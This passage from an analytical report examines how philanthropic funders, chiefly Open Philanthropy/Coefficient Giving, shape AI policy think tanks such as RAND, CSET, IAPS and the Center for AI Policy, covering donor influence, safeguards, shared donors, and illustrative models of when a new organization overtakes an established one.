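| CLTR | 2024–2027 | £7 million, with the full match | £10 million | 70% |
| IAPS | 2025–2027 | $5.8 million a year | Total income unknown | Over 50% unless others give $5.8 million a year |

The periods don't match exactly, since RAND's financial year ends in September. The CLTR figure is also correct only if CLTR had no income beyond the grant and the matched gifts. CLTR had raised several million dollars from other donors by 2022, so the true share may be lower.

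A donor's share of an institution's total funding can also understate how much the institution's AI staff depend on that donor. A donor-funded analyst at CAST, RAND's AI and security centre, may depend on the donor almost as much as an analyst at IAPS does. The main difference is that RAND might be able to move the analyst to one of its hundreds of other projects.

### Influence without instructions

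A funder can change what think tanks publish by choosing whom to pay, without asking anyone to change a sentence. For example, say there are 100 AI policy analysts, and half of them want the government to license advanced AI. If a donor hires 20 of the supporters and five of the opponents, four-fifths of the donor's analysts will support licensing, though none of them has changed their mind. In an article about CSET's links to the Biden White House, the Washington Examiner wrote that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that some critics think this gives rich people's preferences more presence in policy debates.

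Choosing a leader extends the funder's influence further, because the leader hires staff and decides which projects to drop. Open Philanthropy named no topics when it gave RAND money for Matheny to allocate, but it already knew what he thought was important. It had made a similar choice at CSET, where it had also assessed his colleagues.

Sponsors openly influence the choice of subject, too. RAND tells prospective clients that its research questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". The research can still be honest, but subjects that nobody pays for get much less attention.

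The need to renew a grant puts pressure on analysts even if the funder never mentions it. Suppose a think tank's director believes that publishing a certain report would raise the chance of losing the funder's next grant by five percentage points. RAND would be slightly more likely to lose about 3 per cent of its income, while IAPS would be slightly more likely to lose most of its income, and its director may delay the report for a year, judging that it needs more work.

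Self-censorship is very hard to detect because a paper that nobody wrote leaves no record. There is no well-known case of Open Philanthropy ending a think tank's grant because it disliked a finding. That is mildly reassuring, but there would also be no such cases if grantees avoided findings the funder might dislike. Interviews with former staff would be better evidence, especially if they covered projects the staff had considered and dropped.

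### Research on donors and think tanks

Most research on donor influence concerns companies and governments. The economist Marianne Bertrand and four colleagues studied public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a non-profit received money from a company's foundation, it became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. The timing suggests that companies did more than fund existing allies, though a company could also time its gifts to help an ally prepare for a particular rule.

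The sociologist Justin Farrell compared more than 40,000 texts from 164 organizations that opposed mainstream views on climate change. Organizations with corporate funding wrote about different themes than those without it and were more likely to produce polarizing material. This is weaker evidence of influence, because companies may have chosen to fund groups that already wrote that way.

In some cases the connection was more direct. In 2014 the New York Times reported on a $5 million agreement between Norway's government and the Center for Global Development, under which the centre was to press American officials for more foreign aid money. Its staff may well have believed in the cause already, but the agreement still tied Norway's payment to a political goal.

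In 2017, the Washington think tank New America lost a team that studied monopolies. The team's leader, Barry Lynn, had praised a large European fine against Google that June. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family foundation had together given New America more than $21 million. New America denied that Google was behind the split and blamed Lynn's conduct. His team continued as a separate organization, the Open Markets Institute. New America was an established institution with many donors, but having those advantages doesn't guarantee that a think tank's researchers can safely criticize one of its largest donors.

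Norway and Google wanted something specific from the government. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted officials to take certain dangers seriously, which gave it less reason to suppress an inconvenient paper. But a donor with sincere beliefs can still select people who share them, and may be less likely than a company to notice it is doing so.

### Written safeguards

IAPS has barred money from for-profit organizations since Rethink Priorities announced IAPS's launch. The policy on IAPS's governance page goes further by ruling out any money that IAPS believes might compromise its intellectual independence and limiting its sources to non-profits and individual donors.

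The broader wording still leaves a large gap. An AI company can't give to IAPS, but an employee who got rich from that company's shares can, and so can a foundation that owns some of them. IAPS could reject such gifts only under its test for compromising money, which relies on its own judgement. It has evidently decided that taking a large part of its budget from one foundation passes that test.

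The AI Now Institute, which often criticizes technology companies, lists foundations as its current funders. Most of its money isn't tied to particular projects, and the institute bars funders from dictating its findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Intellectual Independence Policy* focuses more on staff conduct. Employees and advisers develop their own work and must meet standards of professional ethics.

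Disclosure is the usual safeguard at older institutions. CSIS's *Our Donors* names supporters who gave at least $5,000 in a year and groups them into foundations, companies and governments. RAND's list starts at $100,000. These lists help readers decide how far to trust a report on a subject in which a donor has an interest, but they don't prevent donor influence.

These rules deal with improper requests better than with dependence. A foundation can follow all of them and still decline to renew a grant. Longer grants would help, as would a promise of a year's notice and enough money to wind down or find another donor. Open Philanthropy did something like this when it gave the Foundation for American Innovation an exit grant. A think tank could also limit the share of its budget that any one donor supplies, though a 50 per cent limit might just make IAPS smaller.

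### What agreement is worth to the funder

This funder has an unusually strong reason to want grantees who share its aims, because it often doesn't know whether reaching a policy goal would help or harm. In its 2020 example, a 20 per cent chance of harm cut the expected value of a $1 million grant from 40 units of benefit to 20. The funder can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire.

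Open Philanthropy found this problem more common in AI governance than in some of its other work, such as grants for technical AI alignment research. It had no firm list of policy goals to support because its views were still changing. A grantee with the same doubts might drop a proposal once new evidence counted against it.

Agreement with the funder could also outweigh a famous name. For example, a small group that the funder trusts completely might have a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and no chance of harm, giving it an expected value of 40 units. A better-known institution with twice the influence might have a 40 per cent chance of producing 200 units of benefit and a 20 per cent chance of doing 200 units of harm. Its expected value is also 40 units, because its extra influence only offsets the extra risk. If its chance of harm were 30 per cent, its expected value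 would be 20 units. Above 40 per cent, the grant would do more harm than good on average, and greater influence would increase the net harm.

The funder estimates these chances itself, which is the weak point. A group that agrees with the funder will probably share its mistakes, so the true chance of harm is unlikely to be zero. If the funder has misjudged a policy, a loyal grantee will pursue the wrong policy more reliably than an independent grantee would.

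### Paying people who disagree

Critics can be worth their cost for the same reason. The $1 million grant in the 2020 example has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Suppose the funder first pays a sceptical researcher $100,000 to look for problems. The researcher catches half of the harmful cases in time for the funder to cancel them, but also wrongly persuades the funder to cancel one in ten of the good ones. The chance of harm falls to 10 per cent and the chance of benefit to 36 per cent, so the grant's expected value rises from 20 units to 26. Each extra unit costs about $17,000, compared with $50,000 per unit for the original grant.

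Critics won't do their job well if they expect the funder to ignore them, or if they soften their objections to get another grant. A grant is more useful when the recipient can afford to lose it. That favours an established institution, whose researchers can often find other sponsors and work beside colleagues with different priorities. A new group can also employ sceptics, but its founders usually started it because they shared a view of the problem.

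In 2016, Open Philanthropy warned that its style of grantmaking could leave decisions to an insulated set of people who reinforced each other's views. Berger and Oehlsen later described disagreement among grantees as an intended part of their approach. It's hard to tell how wide that disagreement is, because people can argue fiercely about export controls and still all expect AI to be extremely dangerous.

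Disagreement among grantees is more useful in research than in advocacy. A funder can compare two conflicting papers before it acts, but it gains much less from paying one group to promote a bill and another to stop it, unless it thinks Congress should hear both arguments. This suggests funding independent institutions to study open questions, and groups that closely share the funder's aims to advocate for the few policies it has come to trust.

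### The Center for AI Policy

Jason Green-Lowe thinks AI safety funders already pay for too much research and too little advocacy. He was the executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that closed in 2025 after failing to raise enough money. CAIP wanted Congress to require private safety audits for the most advanced AI systems and to have a small government office that would check the audits and could block a system's release.

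Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP in June 2023, and it never had more than ten full-time employees. In just under two years, its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices, about four a week. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was also the only group listed as endorsing a bill to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

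Green-Lowe argues that research on AI policy achieves little until someone turns it into a bill and persuades members of Congress to support it. He estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate. A former employee, writing in the September 2025 post-mortem *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, considered five to one more realistic and put advocacy at less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding.

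The post-mortem suggests that the funders' backgrounds may be partly responsible. It cites a count in which the major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. Academic researchers may find it easier to judge a paper than a lobbying campaign. Some critics also want funders to score applications against published criteria, as many public grantmakers do, so that rejected groups can see why they were turned down.

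These ratios don't show what the right balance would be. One advocate might need the work of five researchers, or one good paper might be enough for 20 advocates. The law is also an obstacle. CAIP was a type of non-profit that could lobby freely, but American donors couldn't deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income. Many foundations can't easily support such groups, although Coefficient Giving's Action Fund can pay for lobbying.

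Funders also worry that a poor campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a flawed law. The former employee shared this worry but replied that AI was entering politics with or without safety advocates, and argued that funders can't keep waiting for more research if transformative AI might arrive within five years. That is a strong reply to Coefficient Giving, which now says transformative AI could arrive within a few years.

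CAIP hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early. People familiar with the funders told the former employee that these problems mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy. After hearing this, the writer gave CAIP's mistakes more weight.

Funders have also supported some advocacy. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* lists the campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws among the influential projects that relied on philanthropy. The broader criticism of the balance between research and advocacy therefore seems stronger than the complaint that funders should have rescued CAIP.

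CAIP closed even though it agreed with the main funders that AI could be catastrophic, and even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety donor, had supported it more than once. An established think tank in the same position would probably have lost its AI project and kept its other work. Directors of young groups can see this, and some may choose safer projects as a result.

### Separate groups with the same donor

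Several groups that warn about AI appear in the news as independent voices although they share donors. Crozier (2026) presented this overlap as a reason for suspicion in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours approvingly told readers that news coverage of an alarming AI development will probably quote someone whose work depends on grants. The charity has itself received several grants from Open Philanthropy.

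Sharing a donor affects how much groups' agreement should persuade a policymaker, even if the groups don't coordinate or take orders. Suppose three think tanks each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and all three give the same answer. If they reached it independently, and either answer seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that they are right is about 93 per cent. If all three rely on the same assumption, which the donor looked for when choosing them, the chance could be as low as 70 per cent. An official who hears from all three may think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

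In 2024 letters to federal agencies, Senator Cruz made a more serious accusation, suggesting that AI fellows from outside organizations were shaping policy to benefit those organizations' funders. He named Moskovitz. Supporting such a claim would take evidence beyond a shared donor, such as advice that changed after a grant or a fellow who hid a conflict of interest.

Think tanks could answer much of this criticism by disclosing any donor they share whenever they sign a joint letter or testify on the same panel. Readers would then know that the groups' judgements might not all be independent. Disclosure would also protect groups that reached their conclusions before they received any money.

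### The Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first major fundraising round, worth $124 million, in early 2021. The *Washington Examiner* reported that in 2025 he moved his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He therefore no longer expects to profit personally from the shares.

The charity still has more to spend on malaria or AI safety if Anthropic's share price rises, and a rule that hurt Anthropic could leave it with less. Think tanks that take the charity's money might therefore recommend policies that affect its assets. This motive is weaker than greed, since nobody personally profits, but grantmakers also care about the size of their budgets.

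There is no public evidence that the shares influenced a think tank grant. Some policies these think tanks support, including security requirements and outside testing, would cost Anthropic money. But Anthropic has often favoured rules on AI, so a critic can explain nearly any safety proposal as a way to help it against smaller rivals. Selling the shares on a fixed schedule would remove most of this suspicion. It might also cost the charity a great deal if the price kept rising, leaving less money for grants.

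### The attacks of September 2026

The funder's association with effective altruism became a bigger political problem in September 2026. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described a series of attacks by Trump administration officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and of trying to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called its ideology dangerous, and the department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

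Forlini doubted that the campaign was working. In a recent Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But public opinion gives limited protection to a think tank whose work depends on access to the Pentagon, because officials can stop inviting its analysts without persuading any voters.

An established institution faces this risk differently from a new one. In the year to September 2025, RAND received about $185 million from the Army, the Air Force, the Secretary of War's office and other national security agencies. That was 39 per cent of the revenue listed on its funding page, and far more than Open Philanthropy ever supplied. RAND can therefore ignore a philanthropist more easily than IAPS can, but it has more reason to fear officials who dislike that philanthropist, because IAPS has no comparable government income to lose.

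A mixture of donors helps most when they want different things. At RAND, a defence official and an AI safety funder might both pay for a study of how to protect AI models from theft. They might disagree about a study that recommends slowing AI development, and the official controls far more of the money. The safety funder can't assume that RAND would publish such a study just because the funder left it free to do so.

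### Whether new donors would help

Coefficient Giving has argued that AI safety needs more philanthropic funders, and many may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The estimate depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and only some of the money would go to AI safety.

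Even one-tenth of 1 per cent of it, or $40 million a year, could transform the finances of small think tanks. That is almost seven times the funder's yearly support for IAPS. A director with three or four large donors could publish a report that one of them disliked and still expect to pay the staff.

The new donors may not be very independent of each other, however. Many would have made their money at the companies that the think tanks study. IAPS's ban on money from companies would not exclude these donors, because they would be giving as individuals or through foundations. They might also follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, in which case their donations would still reflect the judgement of one group of grantmakers.

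Stan also pointed out that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would rise and fall with those companies' value. If AI shares fell sharply, several donors might cut their grants in the same year, and a think tank with five such donors could be in nearly as much trouble as one with a single donor. Donors whose money comes from another industry and whose own staff choose their grants would do more for a think tank's independence, even if they gave less.

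## How quickly each route produces work

Before a grant produces anything useful, the funder has to approve the money, someone has to agree to lead the work, and the leader needs staff and a legal body that can employ them. The staff then need time to write something, and officials need a reason to read it. An established institution can skip some of these steps, but in practice this has saved less time than one might expect.

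### From the grant to the first report

| Step | RAND | CSET | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Matheny, president since July 2022 | Matheny, with a team assembled before the grant | Managers already at Rethink Priorities |
| Grant | April 2023 | January 2019 | 2022 to Rethink Priorities, January 2024 to IAPS |
| Legal set-up | None needed | Through Georgetown | Through Rethink Priorities |
| Staff | Nearly 2,000 across RAND | 2 in December 2018, 53 full-time after three years | 11 in June 2023 |
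| First publication | Interim report on AI security, 2023 | September 2019 | Late September 2023 |
| Early contact with government | Senate testimony, September 2023 | 200 briefings by May 2020 | Mostly private |

RAND had access to Congress before it received its first AI gift in April 2023. Matheny had testified to a Senate committee on 8 March, in testimony published as *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). But the gift paid for two programmes that didn't yet exist, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, so even RAND had some setting up to do.

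On 19 September, five months after the gift, Alstott (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee his recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He was the founding director of RAND's technology policy centre. He had also held two White House posts and managed programmes in the intelligence community, according to a SCAI conference biography, *Jeff Alstott* (2025). With that experience, he could probably have given much of his testimony without a research fund.

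The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists the other witnesses as Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen, who ran an AI centre at CSIS. Open Philanthropy had published no AI grant to CSIS since the small planning grant of 2020. An established institution could evidently get an AI expert before the Senate without Open Philanthropy's help, so RAND's five months are better evidence of how fast RAND could move than of how much the gift sped it up.

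CSET published its first papers about eight months after its grant. It had two employees in December 2018 and announced itself on 28 February 2019, the same day Muehlhauser (2019) explained the funder's support in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. It then gave briefings much faster than it published, so counting only reports would understate how quickly it produced work. According to CSET, its staff gave their 200th briefing to policymakers in May 2020 and published their 50th piece of analysis that September.

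Influence on a law took longer. CSET prioritised computer chips at the start, when little research existed on their importance to national security. CSET says Congress incorporated its findings and recommendations into the CHIPS for America Act, which became law with the annual defence bill in January 2021, two years after the grant. This is CSET's own account, and many others also wanted the law.

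Eight months understates how long a new centre takes to produce work, because Matheny had recruited his founding team before the grant. Open Philanthropy hasn't said how long the recruiting took.

IAPS is harder to time. It grew out of a team that already worked at Rethink Priorities, so it had almost no delay if the clock starts at its launch. Matsakis reported that Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance. The team published some research under Rethink Priorities' name that year. IAPS began publishing under its own name in late September 2023, between 9 and 21 months after the 2022 grant and at least three months before the first grant in its own name.

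The team also worked around its lack of contacts. In June 2023, Aird and colleagues (2023) wrote in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* that their American regulation group would spend the next three months advising people at think tanks, technical organizations and government institutions who had the "connections and mainstream credibility" to influence policy directly, and would build its own connections later. This got the work to officials sooner, but it made a new group's speed depend partly on older ones.

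None of the three had to search for a leader after the money arrived. A funder that starts with only an idea has to find one, and that search could easily be the longest step. Coefficient Giving gives new founders 9 to 18 months to develop an idea, then 18 to 36 months to launch and expand. A founder who used both periods in full would take 27 to 54 months, though a promising one can apply for the second stage after three months.

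### Review and recruitment

RAND applies its quality standards at the start of a project, during it, and again once there is a draft, according to its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022). It doesn't publish how long this takes, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, its report on protecting AI models from theft, gives a rough idea. An interim version appeared in 2023, and RAND sent the final one to newsletter readers on 30 May 2024 (*One Way to Make AI More Secure*, 2024), about 13 months after Open Philanthropy's first gift. RAND (2024) says gifts from its supporters funded the report but doesn't name the supporters.

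Review accounts for only part of that time. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, held workshops, and asked specialists to estimate which attackers could carry out which kinds of theft. Two reviewers, one at RAND and one at CNAS, then commented on the report. A careful new group would have needed much of the same time.

RAND can also publish results before it finishes a study. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, it announced preliminary results from its study of AI and biological attacks in *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). It announced later results 100 days after the preliminary ones, in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The risk of early release is that officials may remember the preliminary finding and miss the correction.

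New groups lose more time to recruitment. In June 2023, decision-makers wanted more work from Aird's team than its 11 people could supply. The team had enough managers and operations staff to take on more researchers, but it needed more funding and hoped to start hiring in September or October. Its China group had only one person, so if he had left, its work would have stopped until the team found a replacement.

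CSET hired and lost people quickly. In its first three years it employed 95 staff and 78 students, and it ended that period with 53 full-time staff. Some of the 95 may have been part-time, but CSET must still have spent a good deal of effort replacing people. Nineteen former staff and students had left for public service, as CSET intended.

A small group can be quicker once it has its staff. Aird's team found that events were overtaking its longer strategic projects, so it split them into shorter ones. Most of its four research areas had begun only that spring. One of them, on what AI companies should do to prevent catastrophes, was due to publish recommendations every two to four weeks from mid-August. By the time Rethink Priorities introduced IAPS, its list of teams had shrunk to three and no longer included that one. An institution with long government contracts would find it harder to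 change course in a few months.

### Approval and staff time

Coefficient Giving has worked hard to speed up the first step, its own decision. In September 2026, it reported that a typical grant required only one extra sign-off, and that it had shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its standard. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

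That grant went to a founder, so approval need not be slower for a new organization than for RAND. Follow-up money has come quickly on both routes. Open Philanthropy made its second AI gift to RAND six months after the first, and IAPS got its second grant three months after its first, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024* (2024). But fast approval removes only a small part of the delay. The wait between CSET's grant and its first papers was about 20 times as long as Coefficient Giving took to approve Tsimerman's funding.

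Staff time is the funder's main constraint. Founding an organization probably takes more of it than renewing a grant, because in a renewal the grantmaker already knows the leader and has read the organization's work. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both thought founding took more effort, but neither estimated the hours.

The comparison changes if the new organization is very large. Resolution's $160 million grant was about 360 times the size of the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 grant for AI governance. Even if Resolution's grant took grantmakers 100 times as many hours, it took fewer hours per dollar. Few Washington think tanks could spend that much. The renewals for Epoch AI and Redwood Research, worth about $70 million each, were probably a better use of grantmakers' time than either grant. A shortage of grantmaking staff is therefore a reason to make large renewals, but is not by itself a reason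 to found new organizations.

### When a new organization catches up

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a funder can pay $1 million a year to either an established institution or a new organization. The established one starts work after three months and spends 50 per cent of the money on what the funder wants. The new one starts after 18 months and spends 90 per cent on it. Neither spends anything before it starts.

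After *t* years, the established institution has done 0.5 × (*t* − 0.25) million dollars' worth of the desired work, and the new organization has done 0.9 × (*t* − 1.5) million dollars' worth. The new organization catches up after about 3.1 years, when each has done roughly $1.4 million worth. By then the new organization has spent $1.6 million and the established one $2.8 million.

If officials give the new organization's work only 70 per cent as much weight as an established think tank's, each year of its spending is worth $630,000 instead of $900,000, and it overtakes the think tank only after about 6.3 years. If they give it less than about 56 per cent as much weight, it never does. There is too little research on credibility to tell which of these figures is closest, and officials might give a new group led by former officials just as much weight as an established one.

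The next table starts from the 3.1-year case and changes one input at a time by a fifth, in the direction that is worse for the new organization.

| Input | Original | Changed to | New one overtakes after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Established institution's start | 0.25 years | 0.2 years | 3.1 years |
| New organization's start | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Established institution's share | 50% | 60% | 4.0 years |
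| New organization's share | 90% | 72% | 4.3 years |

How soon a new organization overtakes an established one depends most on the value of the new organization's spending, which falls if its staff drift to other subjects or officials discount their work. The next most important factor is the share of the established institution's spending that goes to the right subjects. If a funder found an institution that spent 80 per cent on them, the new organization would need 11.5 years to overtake it. A funder can therefore gain more by choosing a host whose researchers already care about the problem, as Open Philanthropy did with Danzig at CNAS, than by speeding up a founder's first year.

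The starting date still matters. If the new organization needed eight months, as CSET did, instead of 18, it would overtake the established think tank after only 1.2 years, or 2.3 years with the 70 per cent discount. That requires a leader with a team ready, and few leaders have one.

Few of the funder's think tank grants last longer than three years. In the original example, a new organization's three-year grant would come up for renewal just before the organization overtook the established one. A grantmaker who compared their total output at that point would stop funding the new organization, even though it was about to become the better choice.

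### How soon transformative AI arrives

If work done after transformative AI arrives comes too late, the better choice depends on when it arrives. Using the same numbers without the discount, a funder certain that it will arrive in two years would get $875,000 worth of useful work from the established institution and $450,000 from the new one. If the funder were certain it would arrive in eight years, the figures would be about $3.9 million and $5.9 million.

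If a funder thinks two years and eight years are equally likely, the new organization averages about $3.2 million, compared with $2.4 million for the established institution, because the longer period leaves much more time to work. The funder would prefer the established institution only if it put the chance of two years above 82 per cent. With the 70 per cent discount, that threshold falls to about 28 per cent. Two funders with the same beliefs about AI could therefore reasonably choose differently because they disagree about what officials will read.

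The calculation treats a dollar of work as equally valuable in both cases. But the work may be worth more if only two years remain, because fewer people will have had time to study the problem, and that would favour organizations that can start now.

However, an organization need not be old to start now. IAPS already has researchers, a sponsor and some contacts. If it could begin new work in three months and spend 90 per cent of the money on the funder's aims, it would outperform the established institution from the first day, unless officials gave its work less than about 56 per cent as much weight as the institution's. Short timelines are therefore a reason to expand existing organizations, including young ones. Coefficient Giving is already doing a lot of this. Its renewed funding for Epoch AI is more than double its support over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its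 capacity.

Yet Coefficient Giving is trying to found more organizations even though it cites the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. Part of its reason is that no organization is doing some of the necessary work. That is mostly untrue of general AI policy in Washington, but where it is true, the reason holds up well. If the established institution in the example would spend only 10 per cent of the money on the neglected subject, the new one would overtake it after about 1.7 years, almost as soon as it opened.

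Coefficient Giving also wants the field to be ready for new donors. It argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. CSET's growth supports the point about hiring, since it took about three years to reach 53 full-time staff even with $55 million promised. But this reason holds only if the critical decisions about AI are not made very soon. An organization founded in 2026 to absorb donations in 2029 is of little use if those decisions are over by 2028, and the donations are uncertain.

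Established institutions can also absorb new money, as RAND did when donations to it nearly tripled in a single year. But they may spend much of it on other subjects, so the funder would still have to choose between speed and agreement.

The better defence of founding organizations is that Coefficient Giving doesn't know when transformative AI will come. Oehlsen says she is uncertain about her own projections and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes longer. One team, started by Claire Zabel, plans for it to arrive within a few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates. Founding organizations makes sense as part of that mix, in case there is more time than the funder fears.

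Once a funder has decided to found an organization, urgency is a reason not to wait. In the original example, if the funder puts off the decision by six months, the new organization overtakes the established one after 4.2 years instead of 3.1.
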